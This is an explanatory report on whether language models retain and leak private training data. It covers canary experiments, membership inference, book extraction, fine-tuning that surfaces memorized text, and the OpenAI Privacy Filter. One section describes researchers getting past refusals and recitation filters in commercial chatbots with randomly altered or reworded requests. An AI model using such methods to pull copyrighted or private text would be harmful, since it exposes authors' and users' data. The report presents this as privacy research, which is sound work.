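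Morris and colleagues also studied membership inference, in which a tester guesses whether an example was in the training data. They trained models on real text without duplicates and found that larger datasets made guessing harder. Their formula predicts that a test based on the model's loss will do no better than chance once there are more than about 100 training tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. But this prediction, too, is for the average example, and it covers only loss-based tests. In some of their smaller models, membership inference worked almost perfectly even though the researchers could not extract any of the text.

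### Extracting conversations from a task bot

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to training on private sessions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 8,438 conversations from MultiWOZ, a public dataset of conversations about restaurants, trains and other services. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They expected this to reduce memorization and so make the training conversations harder to extract.

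After each message from the user, a bot of this kind writes a structured summary of what the user wants, such as "Restaurant (price_range=expensive, food=Chinese, area=north)". It then looks up matching restaurants and replies. The loss covered the summaries and replies but not the user's messages, so the researchers tried to extract summaries. Their evidence doesn't establish their claim that nobody could extract the messages, because the bot never learned to predict them. Text outside the loss still affects how training changes the weights, as Schwarzschild and colleagues point out. The summaries also contain much of what the user said.

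The attacker in this experiment can see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, but not its weights. In the simpler attack, the prompt contains only the words that open every summary. The attacker draws 10,000 samples, removes duplicates and keeps the 100 that seem most familiar to the model. The second attack adds part of a summary from the training data to the prompt, to simulate an attacker who already knows some of a person's travel plans.

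| Attack | Summaries that match the training data | Single values that match |
|---|---|---|
| No hint, ordinary sampling without ranking | 14% | 15% |
| No hint, best results with ranking | 42% | 76% |
| Part of a summary as a hint, best results | over 70% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of the attacker's candidates, not of the training data. Ordinary sampling without a hint found 336 matching summaries, and the attacks with hints found thousands.

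The results show that a fine-tuned bot can reveal structured details of conversations, but they probably overstate how much is extraction in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues counted a summary as a match if it was identical to any training summary or to part of one. Many matches were short and ordinary, such as a train on Friday for two people. A bot trained without that conversation could easily produce the same summary, and the match rates include such cases. An attacker would also rarely have hints as good as those in the second attack.

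Longer hints at first made the attack less accurate, which surprised the researchers because longer prompts usually help extraction. They traced this partly to how they had split each conversation into one training example per turn, with each example repeating the user's earlier requests. A price range mentioned at the start of a ten-turn conversation therefore appeared in ten examples, while a detail from the last turn appeared in one. A company that divides sessions this way could repeat a secret many times in training even if the user typed it only once.

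### Whether reward leaves less behind

All these models learned by imitation. The Thinking Machines article argues that policy-gradient methods, such as the one that rewards accepted code edits, might leave less behind, because the reward is a single number and a session can contain thousands of tokens. In imitation, every token supplies information about what the model should have written, whereas a policy gradient gets roughly one bit from a whole attempt if the reward only records success or failure.

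In one of the article's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. Those roughly 320,000 attempts gave it at most about 320,000 bits to absorb. A LoRA add-on with 3 million parameters should have ample room for this, and it learned as well as a model in which training could change every weight.

The article also gives a more exact version of the argument. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, then

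I(update; reward function | history) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂(number of possible advantage values)

The left side is the information an update contains about the reward function, that is, what the graders want. With only two possible values, this information is at most one bit.

This bound does not cover the conversation, which enters the update through the gradient, with one number for each trainable weight. The derivation can leave out the gradient because, given the model's history, the gradient does not depend on the reward function. The whole gradient enters the update unless the advantage is zero, in which case the conversation can affect the update only through other terms in the loss. The article is about how large an add-on has to be, and its bound does not limit what a model retains from a private prompt.

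The article applies its estimate for reward only to policy-gradient methods with one reward at the end. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, notes that if every token has its own reward, the information can grow with the length of the reply. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle, because counting bits this way suggests that models should learn very little from it.

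Reward training reinforces only text the model has produced itself, which is a better reason to expect it to retain fewer secrets. If the API key is not in the prompt, the model has practically no chance of guessing it, so training will never reward it. If the key is in the prompt, the model may repeat it, but the OpenAI canary experiment suggests that rewarding this mostly strengthens copying from the prompt. The key could also affect only the reward, for instance if a task succeeds only with the right key. Learning all 128 bits from success and failure would then take at least 128 attempts.

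This protection is much weaker for the user's unpublished idea for a proof. A model that reaches the idea once in 10,000 attempts can be rewarded for it, and training will then make the model reach it more often.

### Two tests of membership after reward training

Two studies tested what models retain from reward training by trying to identify which problems a model had trained on. Both used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. They report AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random example from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

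In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared imitation and reward on the same model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. They put 64 mathematics problems among 640 training prompts and held out another 64 for comparison. One copy of the model learned to imitate written solutions. Another tried to solve the problems and was rewarded mainly for correct final answers. Both copies saw each problem the same number of times. The researchers then used each copy's loss on the written solutions to guess which problems had been in training.

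| Training | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Imitation, one epoch | 0.661 |
| Imitation, two epochs | 0.908 |
| Reward, same exposure as one epoch | 0.493 |
| Reward, same exposure as two epochs | 0.494 |

The contrast is large, but the test favored reward training. The reward-trained model was given only the problems and a check on its final answers, so it had no written solutions to memorize.

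The researchers did find a small trace of the training in how well this model solved the problems. Before training, it got 14.1% of its attempts right on the 64 training problems and 13.2% on the others. Afterward, it got 17.0% and 8.8%. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.8 to 15.9.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, had already built a test for such changes in behavior. It requires a copy of the model from before the reward training. For each problem, the tester samples several answers from the model before and after that training, then measures the changes in the success rate and the answers' probabilities. A classifier trained on problems whose membership in the training data is known combines these measurements into a score.

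On models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this test reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84. Tests based on the probability of particular answers reached only 0.50 to 0.65. When Liu and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 1,000 problems outside the training set, their test identified 7% to 15% of the training problems. It worked best on problems where the model's performance was still changing, with an AUC of up to 0.94. On problems that the model already solved every time, it did little better than chance.

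The studies agree that reward training can change how a model handles particular prompts, and that tests based on fixed text detect little. They differ in how visible the change is, probably in large part because they used different amounts of training. Dai and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of two epochs, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 60 and found that their test was also close to chance early in training. An ordinary user would struggle to run the stronger test because it needs the earlier copy of the model and access to its probabilities, both of which the company that trained the model has.

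Dai and colleagues conclude that a model retains more of an example when the training signal depends more on the example's own text. In another experiment, they took models that had already imitated a set of examples and rewarded them for reconstructing the text. This revealed a clear difference between examples that had been in the training data and examples that had not. The same principle could apply to coding agents. If a provider rewards an edit for how closely it matches the code a programmer finally kept, the reward depends on the private code and the training is closer to imitation. A reward based on whether the programmer accepted the edit depends on that code much less.

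Neither study used private conversations or human ratings, and both measured how the models answered a prompt, not whether they could reproduce it. Their results are more directly relevant to the user's proof than to her API key. A company could use her session as a prompt and reward its model for a correct proof without training it to imitate anything she wrote. The model could then get better at finding her proof, but measuring its loss on her text might not reveal that her session was used.

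## What outsiders can recover from released models

Researchers who plant a canary know what they added to the training data. An outsider testing a released chatbot usually doesn't know what was in its training data, can't see its probabilities, and has to get past safeguards against reciting text. Researchers have still recovered long passages from commercial models. Nearly all of this text had already been published, so the results are better evidence of what a model can retain than of what it retains from one private session.

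### Whole books from commercial models

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output text from its training data. The usual test gives a model the opening of a training passage and checks how it continues, but chatbots trained for conversation seldom continue text this way. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr's team instead used an unrelated, repetitive prompt that bypassed the conversational training. They counted an output as training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, exactly matched text in a collection that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

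In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could extract whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked for the rest. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

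They measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. They joined matches separated by a few differing words, then discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
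| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Harry Potter was also an extreme case. Although Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

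The safeguards limited what the models output but left the text in their weights. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. The researchers started again at each chapter and found memorized text that their first attempt had missed. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early runs until the researchers changed the settings and reworded the request. They told the companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later.

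The control was a novel published after all four models had been trained, and no model could continue it. However, all four also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, an older novel in a collection of books widely used for training. A failed attempt therefore does not show that a text was absent from the training data.

GPT-4.1's attempt to reproduce *A Game of Thrones* included characters and events from the book, but no matching passage long enough to count. Leaving out paraphrase hardly matters for a famous novel, because a model could learn the plot from reviews, but a paraphrase of a user's unpublished proof would also score zero.

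### How a small chance grows with repeated tries

The usual test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. The model then picks the most probable token at each step, and the test succeeds if it produces the other 50 exactly. This can miss text that the model might produce when it chooses tokens partly at random, as chatbots normally do. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave an early Llama model the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model picked the most probable token at each step, its continuation differed slightly from the book, so the test failed. When it chose tokens partly at random, it had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text.

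Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly:

p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute p without generating any text. An outsider who cannot has to keep trying. The chance of getting the passage at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a leak on each try, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A company that tries each prompt once will nearly always miss such a leak, while an attacker can easily try 300 times. If the chance per try is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of at least one leak.

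Exact matching also misses passages the model reproduces with a few words changed. When Cooper and colleagues allowed small differences, the share of Wikipedia passages they counted as extractable from OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some of their tests, the model had a more than 85% chance of producing a nearly exact copy of a passage it could not produce exactly. A nearly exact copy of the user's question about her numb hand could reveal as much as the original, but an API key with one wrong character would not work.

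These calculations assume the tester can recognize the right answer. At p = 1%, an attacker who makes 300 tries gets about three correct continuations and may have no way to tell them from the other 297. The API key is an exception, because the attacker can try each candidate on the service the key belongs to.

### Reproducing a text does not prove memorization

A model can output a training text without having memorized it, for example if the user pastes the text into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that some published extraction methods have a subtler version of this problem. One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts success as a sign of memorization. On Llama 2, it worked for a famous quotation from hockey player Wayne Gretzky,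 but it also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

Their paper, published in July 2026, proposes a matched comparison. The tester applies the same procedure to similar texts that the model cannot have seen, and claims memorization only if the suspected training text scores higher than nearly all of them. With N unseen texts, the strength of the evidence is

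p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 5,000 unseen texts scores as high as the tested text, the p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. This p-value is valid only if the unseen texts resemble the tested text in everything that affects the score, except for whether they were in the training data.

The researchers ran the comparison on OLMo 2, whose training data are public, using Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced them for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction would have occurred without memorization. With 50 tokens, the rate was 0.74% for training passages and close to zero for unseen ones.

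This critique weakens claims that rest on a few matching words, including the shorter matches from the task bot. The results from ChatGPT in 2023 and from the four commercial models are much stronger evidence, because they require matches so long that unseen text almost never produces them. The canary experiments are also stronger, because they already make a matched comparison between the planted number and every other number that the researchers could have chosen.

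Cooper and colleagues also reject the opposite claim, that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete texts they never saw. They reply that the studies behind this claim did not account for training data containing near-copies of the "unseen" texts. They criticize, among others, the 2025 study by Morris and colleagues that measured how much a model can hold.

A fixed minimum length is therefore only a substitute for the comparison. Many private details are far shorter than 50 tokens. If a model gives a person's ten-digit phone number a much higher probability than other numbers of the same form, that is good evidence that it memorized the number, while reproducing a much longer passage of standard legal text may be no evidence of memorization.

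The matched comparison can also detect memorized text that no one could realistically extract. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the unseen text was a recent book by the same author. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, gave passages covering 68.5% of the older book a higher probability than any passage original to the newer one. But many of these probabilities were extremely small. Within 100,000 tries per passage, an attacker could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% with small differences. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of extracting it. A company could truthfully say that nobody can extract such a passage in practice, even though the model has memorized it.

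### From famous books to one private session

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorized by another model. Popular books appear in several common training collections and are widely quoted, so a model has probably seen much of their text many times. The rate of under 1% for ordinary Wikipedia passages is a better guide to text that nobody selected for being memorized. Cooper and colleagues found almost no evidence that Llama 3.1 had memorized *Killer Instinct*, even though the whole novel was in its training data.

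A session that appears once among trillions of tokens should usually be harder to extract than any of these. But fine-tuning on sessions uses a much smaller dataset, and some text recurs across sessions. A firm's coding agent may read the same configuration file every time an engineer uses the agent, so a confidential file could appear in thousands of sessions. The results for books apply more closely to that file than to a conversation held once.

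To extract a book from a model, an attacker can look up the book's first sentence and prompt the model with it. To extract the user's session the same way, the attacker would have to know or guess how she began. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT didn't need an opening, but the researchers could recognize training text only by matching it to their reference collection. If ChatGPT had output part of a private conversation, they would not have counted it. The lack of private sessions among published extraction results is therefore weak evidence that models don't retain them.

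### Memorized text that surfaces after more training

Three findings from 2026 suggest that memorized text can be hard to extract from a model until someone trains the model further. The new training data does not have to contain that text.

The best-known claim comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on copyrighted books. It reports that three commercial and open models, fine-tuned to turn plot summaries into prose, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book outside the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. The method gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, sampled 100 answers and counted any five consecutive words that matched anywhere in the book. A model could produce many such matches by rearranging the summary or by chance.

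One of the paper's controls supports this objection. After fine-tuning on invented stories instead of real books, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper describes as near zero. Cooper also notes that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model scored 20–51% even though no single answer contained a matching passage longer than 20 words. The paper does not include the same measurement on books that the models had never seen. Cooper co-authored the other book studies described here and has a professional interest in how researchers measure extraction, but readers can check these objections against the published method.

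The longest passage in a single answer was about 460 words, which neither chance nor the summary can plausibly explain. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text and points to earlier work in which colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles. So fine-tuning can recover some memorized text, but the claim that it recovers most of a book is not well supported.

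In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They taught small open models the email addresses of Enron employees, then trained them on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer addresses. The attacker has the weakened model and knows the format of the answers, but has none of the real addresses. The attacker asks the model for addresses, keeps the answers the model gives the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on them. For one model, this raised the number of test addresses recovered from 42 to 63 out of 100.

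For comparison, a copy of the model that had never seen those 100 addresses could guess 13 of them, presumably because work addresses often follow a pattern. Applying the same fine-tuning changes to this copy left the number at 13. The attack had therefore made it easier to extract what the first model had already learned, without teaching it to guess better.

Training on wrong addresses can help recover real ones because the weights that produce one address also help to produce others. As in the Pythia experiment, the effect depends on the angle between updates. If training on the model-made addresses moves the weights in a similar enough direction to training on the real ones, a small step also makes the real ones more probable. Li and colleagues shuffled the queries so that the names no longer matched the answers the model had given for them, and recovery was just as high. But the effect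 was much weaker when they paired names with random answers, which suggests that this attack is a smaller threat to an API key than to an email address. The attack also gained almost nothing after the researchers had made the model unlearn the addresses.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, found a similar effect without an attacker designing the training. They rewarded three open models for correct answers to 1,052 factual questions, none of which contained email addresses or other private details. Before and after this training, they asked the models for 200 Enron email addresses from the models' earlier training data. They excluded addresses that followed a standard pattern based on a person's name.

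| Model | Recalled before | Recalled after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 15.5% | 37.0% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370, or from 31 addresses to 74. The models produced none of the 100 invented decoy addresses, so the increase did not come from wilder guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused at least as often as before. A company that checked only refusals and general ability before release would have missed the change.

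These gains may be somewhat too high, because they come from the version of each model that recalled the most. The Enron emails have also been public for years, so their addresses are not typical of a session seen once. Still, the result complicates the case for using reward training to protect privacy. Reward training may add little private text to the weights, but it can make text that the model memorized earlier easier to extract.

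### What a clean output test can show

Suppose a company sends a prompt 1,000 times and the private text never appears. If the tries are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the chance of the text appearing on any one try is below about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tries). If the true chance were 0.1%, the company would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the text. Computing the text's probability directly gives a much better answer and is easy for anyone with the weights.

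Whether a passage can be extracted from a released model also depends on what else is in the prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely three open models were to continue 50,000 web passages from their openings, with and without another document placed first. Adding a document made some passages less extractable and others more so, but reduced extraction overall. Many of the passages with the highest probabilities remained extractable either way. However, the study counted a passage as extractable if its continuation had a probability above about one in nine million, so an attacker would have little chance of obtaining passages near that threshold. Most of the passages that changed status were close to it.

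A test that recovers nothing therefore shows only that this version of the model, with its current safeguards, did not output the tested text for the prompts and number of tries used. This helps in judging the risk to a user today, but it does not show that the text is absent from the weights, or that it will stay hidden after the company trains the next version or a customer fine-tunes this one.

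### Membership inference

Membership inference has a narrower aim than extraction, and researchers define it as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to include a text in the training data, trains the model, and gives the tester both the text and the model. The tester then guesses whether the text was included.

A test for whether a text was in the training data has a true-positive rate, the share of training texts it correctly flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of other texts it wrongly flags. AUC, the measure used earlier for reward training, combines these rates over every possible threshold, so a test can have a good AUC and still be useless for accusing a company. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions were in the training data, and a test has a true-positive rate of 37.5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 375 of the training sessions and 9,990 others,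 so fewer than 4% of the flagged sessions would be from the training data.

Many early results on detecting language models' training data looked better than they were. Researchers often used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members (texts in the training data) and later texts as non-members, so a test could separate them by topic or date without detecting any trace of training. For example, an article that mentions an event in 2024 cannot have been in the training data of a model from 2023. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) cite three papers on this problem in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, including *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models*. A blind baseline is a test that does not use the model.

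Tests on pretraining data have often done little better than chance when researchers removed such differences. Fine-tuning leaves a stronger signal. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to recognize it. Older learned attacks required training many imitations of the target model, which is too expensive for large language models. Ilić and colleagues instead fine-tuned ten public models on three collections of text, which gave them as many examples as they needed of text known to be in or out of the fine-tuning data. For each token, the classifier compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of the same model before fine-tuning.

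They then tested the classifier on seven models and four collections that it had never seen.

| Test | AUC | Training texts found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.622 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Learned classifier | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |

The classifier also worked on three models with different internal designs, with AUCs of 0.936 to 0.972. The researchers conclude that the trace comes from training a model to predict text, whatever the model's design. The attack was weakest on texts that were probably in the original model's training data, because fine-tuning changed their probabilities less. Private sessions may therefore be easier to detect than public text, since the original model is unlikely to have been trained on them.

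But these models went through their fine-tuning data three times. The attack also needs the original model and the probabilities for every possible token, and users of a closed chatbot have neither. The researchers have not tested the method on pretraining data or on models trained with human ratings.

Yin and colleagues' more active method requires the model's weights. They fine-tune a copy of the model, rewarding it for reconstructing the candidate texts from their openings. They expect texts from the original training data to become easier to reconstruct than others, and they use this effect, which Zhang and Mireshghallah treat as a privacy risk, to detect which texts the model was trained on.

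The result most relevant to private sessions comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that was partly used to train the open model Tulu 3. The active attack reached an AUC of 0.656, compared with 0.518 for a test based on loss alone. But comparing the model's loss with that of a related model did about as well, at 0.662. A test with an AUC this low can show that a group of conversations probably influenced the model, but it is far too weak to show whether a particular conversation did.

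Some of the attack's better results are hard to interpret. It scored 0.859 on competition mathematics problems, but the training problems came from 2021–2024 and the others from 2025, so differences between the years may have raised the score. In a cleaner experiment, where the researchers divided olympiad problems at random, the active attack scored 0.705, against 0.703 for the comparison with a related model. It had a clear advantage when the researchers paraphrased the problems, at 0.685 against 0.601, so it could be useful when a company trains on rewritten sessions.

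### Testing a user's whole history

A test that is nearly useless on one session may work on a user's whole history. Suppose sessions from the training data score on average 0.25 standard deviations higher than others, and scores follow a normal distribution. For one session, the AUC is only 0.57. Averaging 50 independent scores reduces their spread, so the difference grows to 0.25 × √50 ≈ 1.77 standard deviations and the AUC rises to 0.89. The tester needs some of the user's text but may not need the exact sessions the company trained on, because training on some of a user's sessions can make that user's style and recurring topics more probable in others.

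This calculation is optimistic because one person's sessions resemble each other, so 50 of them supply less information than 50 independent ones. Her writing may also score unusually high or low in any model, whether or not it was in the training data. A fair comparison needs similar sessions of hers that the company did not train on. She might have some if she opted out partway through, but those later sessions could differ in topic and date, which would repeat the problem with the early tests.

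### Why a high score is not proof

Yin and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Zhang and others, note that proving membership rigorously requires a low false-positive rate, which is difficult to establish when the training data are secret. To find the false-positive rate for her session, the user would need to know how it scores in models trained without it, which the company can train but she cannot. She could use other people's texts for comparison instead, but only if they are as predictable as hers, and she may find none if her session contains an unusual proof.

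Her session could also score high because someone else's text in the training data contained the same argument. The test would then detect real memorization, but whoever ran it would attribute it to the wrong source. A false accusation is especially likely after a model produces a striking result, because people will search for private texts that resemble it and test only those.

She can avoid this problem by planting a canary of her own before training. She generates a million random codes of the same form, puts one chosen at random in her session, and keeps the others secret. Because only her random choice distinguishes that code from the others, a model that hadn't trained on it would have a one in a million chance of giving it the highest probability. If the finished model does so, she can prove that the company trained on text from the session, provided she can show that she chose the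 code beforehand and that nobody posted it elsewhere. But she would need access to the model's probabilities, and a filter that removes anything resembling a key might delete the code before training. The test also cannot show whether the model learned her idea.

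## Removing personal details or extracting procedures before training

A company can limit what its model might retain by changing the sessions before training on them. The mildest change is to mask names, numbers and keys. A more drastic one is to extract a procedure from the conversations and discard everything else. Either way, people can inspect the resulting text more easily than they could inspect a model's weights. But masking leaves the user's ideas in place, and text written by a model can carry traces of private data that no reader would notice.

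### How a filter masks a session

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal details so that other software can mask them. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop, so text can be filtered before it leaves the user's machine. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

The filter splits a text into tokens and labels them all in one pass. Unlike a chatbot, it uses the text on both sides of a token, so it can recognize a phone number from the words around it. For each token, it computes the probabilities of 33 labels. One label marks ordinary text, and the other 32 combine eight categories with four positions, since a token can begin, continue or end a private passage, or be the whole passage. The categories are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone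 (such as a date of birth), account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys.

The filter compares whole sequences of labels and picks the best one that obeys the rules. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could produce impossible results, such as a label for the middle of a phone number with no label for its start. Other software then replaces each marked passage with a placeholder such as [PRIVATE_PHONE]. Whoever runs the filter can set it to mask more or less, but masking more also removes more harmless text.

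### How much gets through

Recall is the share of private tokens that the filter finds, and precision is the share of the tokens it marks that are private. On PII-Masking-300k, a large dataset of artificial text in several languages, OpenAI measured a recall of 98.04% and a precision of 94.04%. Correcting mistakes in the dataset's labels raised recall to 98.08% and precision to 96.79%.

At 98% recall, a million identifiers leave

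1,000,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 20,000

in the training data, if each identifier counts as one token. Suppose each session contains five identifiers and the filter misses each of them independently. Then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10% of sessions, keep at least one.

Real misses are correlated, because a filter that misses a user's unusual name in one session will probably miss it in the next. The name can then enter the training data many times. In the filter's model card, OpenAI (2026) lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the things it may fail to detect. The filter may also miss keys that are in new formats or broken up by other symbols, and it sometimes masks harmless strings that look like keys.

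The model card also reports harder tests.

| Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Passwords and keys in program code, corrected | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Medical and legal questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| Short English examples with a clue before the identifier | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| Short English examples with no clue | 81.6% | 58.4% |

The medical and legal questions most resemble the user's question about her numb hand. At 79.5% recall, the filter would miss about 205,000 of a million identifiers. Its precision is better than the score suggests, because this collection counts only details about the person asking as private. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the collection's training examples, the filter reached about 96% precision and recall, so a company that adapts it to its own sessions can do much better than the released version. The filter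 found only 32% of phone numbers when nothing nearby indicated what the number was.

Masking only some copies of a private string can do more harm than missing them all, because it can create the half-redacted examples that models memorized best in the OpenAI canary experiment. Suppose a key appears once in the user's message and once in the reply, and the filter has an independent 96.5% chance of finding each copy. It would mask the first copy and miss the second for 0.965 × 0.035, or about 3.4%, of such keys. The company can avoid most of these cases by searching the whole session for other copies of any string the filter has masked.

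OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee" and recommends human review for sensitive material.

### What perfect masking leaves behind

Even a filter with 100% recall would not protect the unpublished proof. Here is an invented message of the kind the user might send:

> I'm Elena Marsh. My student Tomas Reyes and I have been stuck on this estimate for a year. Everyone bounds the two error terms separately, and the second is always too large. But if you add them before taking absolute values, most of the second cancels against the first. Does that close the gap? You can reach me at elena.marsh@example.org.

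After perfect masking, it reads:

> I'm [PRIVATE_PERSON]. My student [PRIVATE_PERSON] and I have been stuck on this estimate for a year. Everyone bounds the two error terms separately, and the second is always too large. But if you add them before taking absolute values, most of the second cancels against the first. Does that close the gap? You can reach me at [PRIVATE_EMAIL].

Both versions contain the complete idea. None of the eight categories covers it, and a ninth would be hard to define, because the sentence about absolute values looks the same whether it comes from a textbook or from her notes. To tell them apart, a filter would need a record of what mathematicians have already published. Masking may even leave her worse off, since it removes the name that could help someone trace the idea to her.

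### Who reads the filtered text

People also read filtered conversations. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but leaked documents and prompts showed that what they read could include sensitive personal information. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

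Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that OpenAI named Privacy Filter as the tool that strips out this information. Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above a prompt. This summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Anthropic also has people review chats from users who have switched the setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first.

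The memory summary matters because a reader can identify someone without a name by combining ordinary details. Suppose a session shows that its user lives in a city of two million people, is 43 and plays in a professional orchestra. If one resident in 10,000 has that job and one in 70 is that age, the number of people who fit is

2,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/70 ≈ 3

Orchestras publish their players' names, so finding the right player would not take long. The filter has no category for jobs or symptoms. It might mask the city, but the memory summary could still reveal it. A contractor would have to search by hand, whereas a language model with web access could attempt the search for thousands of sessions.

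A company can make the details vaguer. If it changes "cellist" to "musician", and one resident in 500 is a musician, the number of residents who fit the description rises from 3 to about 57. But if playing the cello made her hand numb, the edit also removes what the model could have learned from her case.

### Keeping only the procedure

The most literal way to keep a method and discard the data it came from is to write the method down and train on that. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation*. They turned customer service conversations into flowcharts, had a model invent new conversations that follow the flowcharts, and trained a small model on the new conversations.

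The first step is to choose conversations that together cover every kind of request, such as asking a price or booking a hotel. For MultiWOZ, the public collection used in the task-bot attack, 43 of 9,906 conversations were enough to cover all 264 kinds. A model running on the company's own machines then reduces every exchange in the chosen conversations to a short description, such as "inquire-price", and adds it to the flowchart as a new step unless a matching one already exists. Arrows show which step can follow which. If several companies take part, only their flowcharts leave their machines, and the system merges similar steps.

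Next, the system picks random paths through the combined flowchart, and GPT-4 writes a conversation for each path. The small model trains on the flowchart and these invented conversations, not on real customers' words.

The method kept much of what was useful. On MultiWOZ, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way met all of a customer's requests 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.8% for an earlier system built on GPT-4. The researchers also used more than 30,000 real conversations from four banks in China to produce 12 flowcharts and 1,800 invented conversations, and tried the resulting system on real calls about debt repayment.

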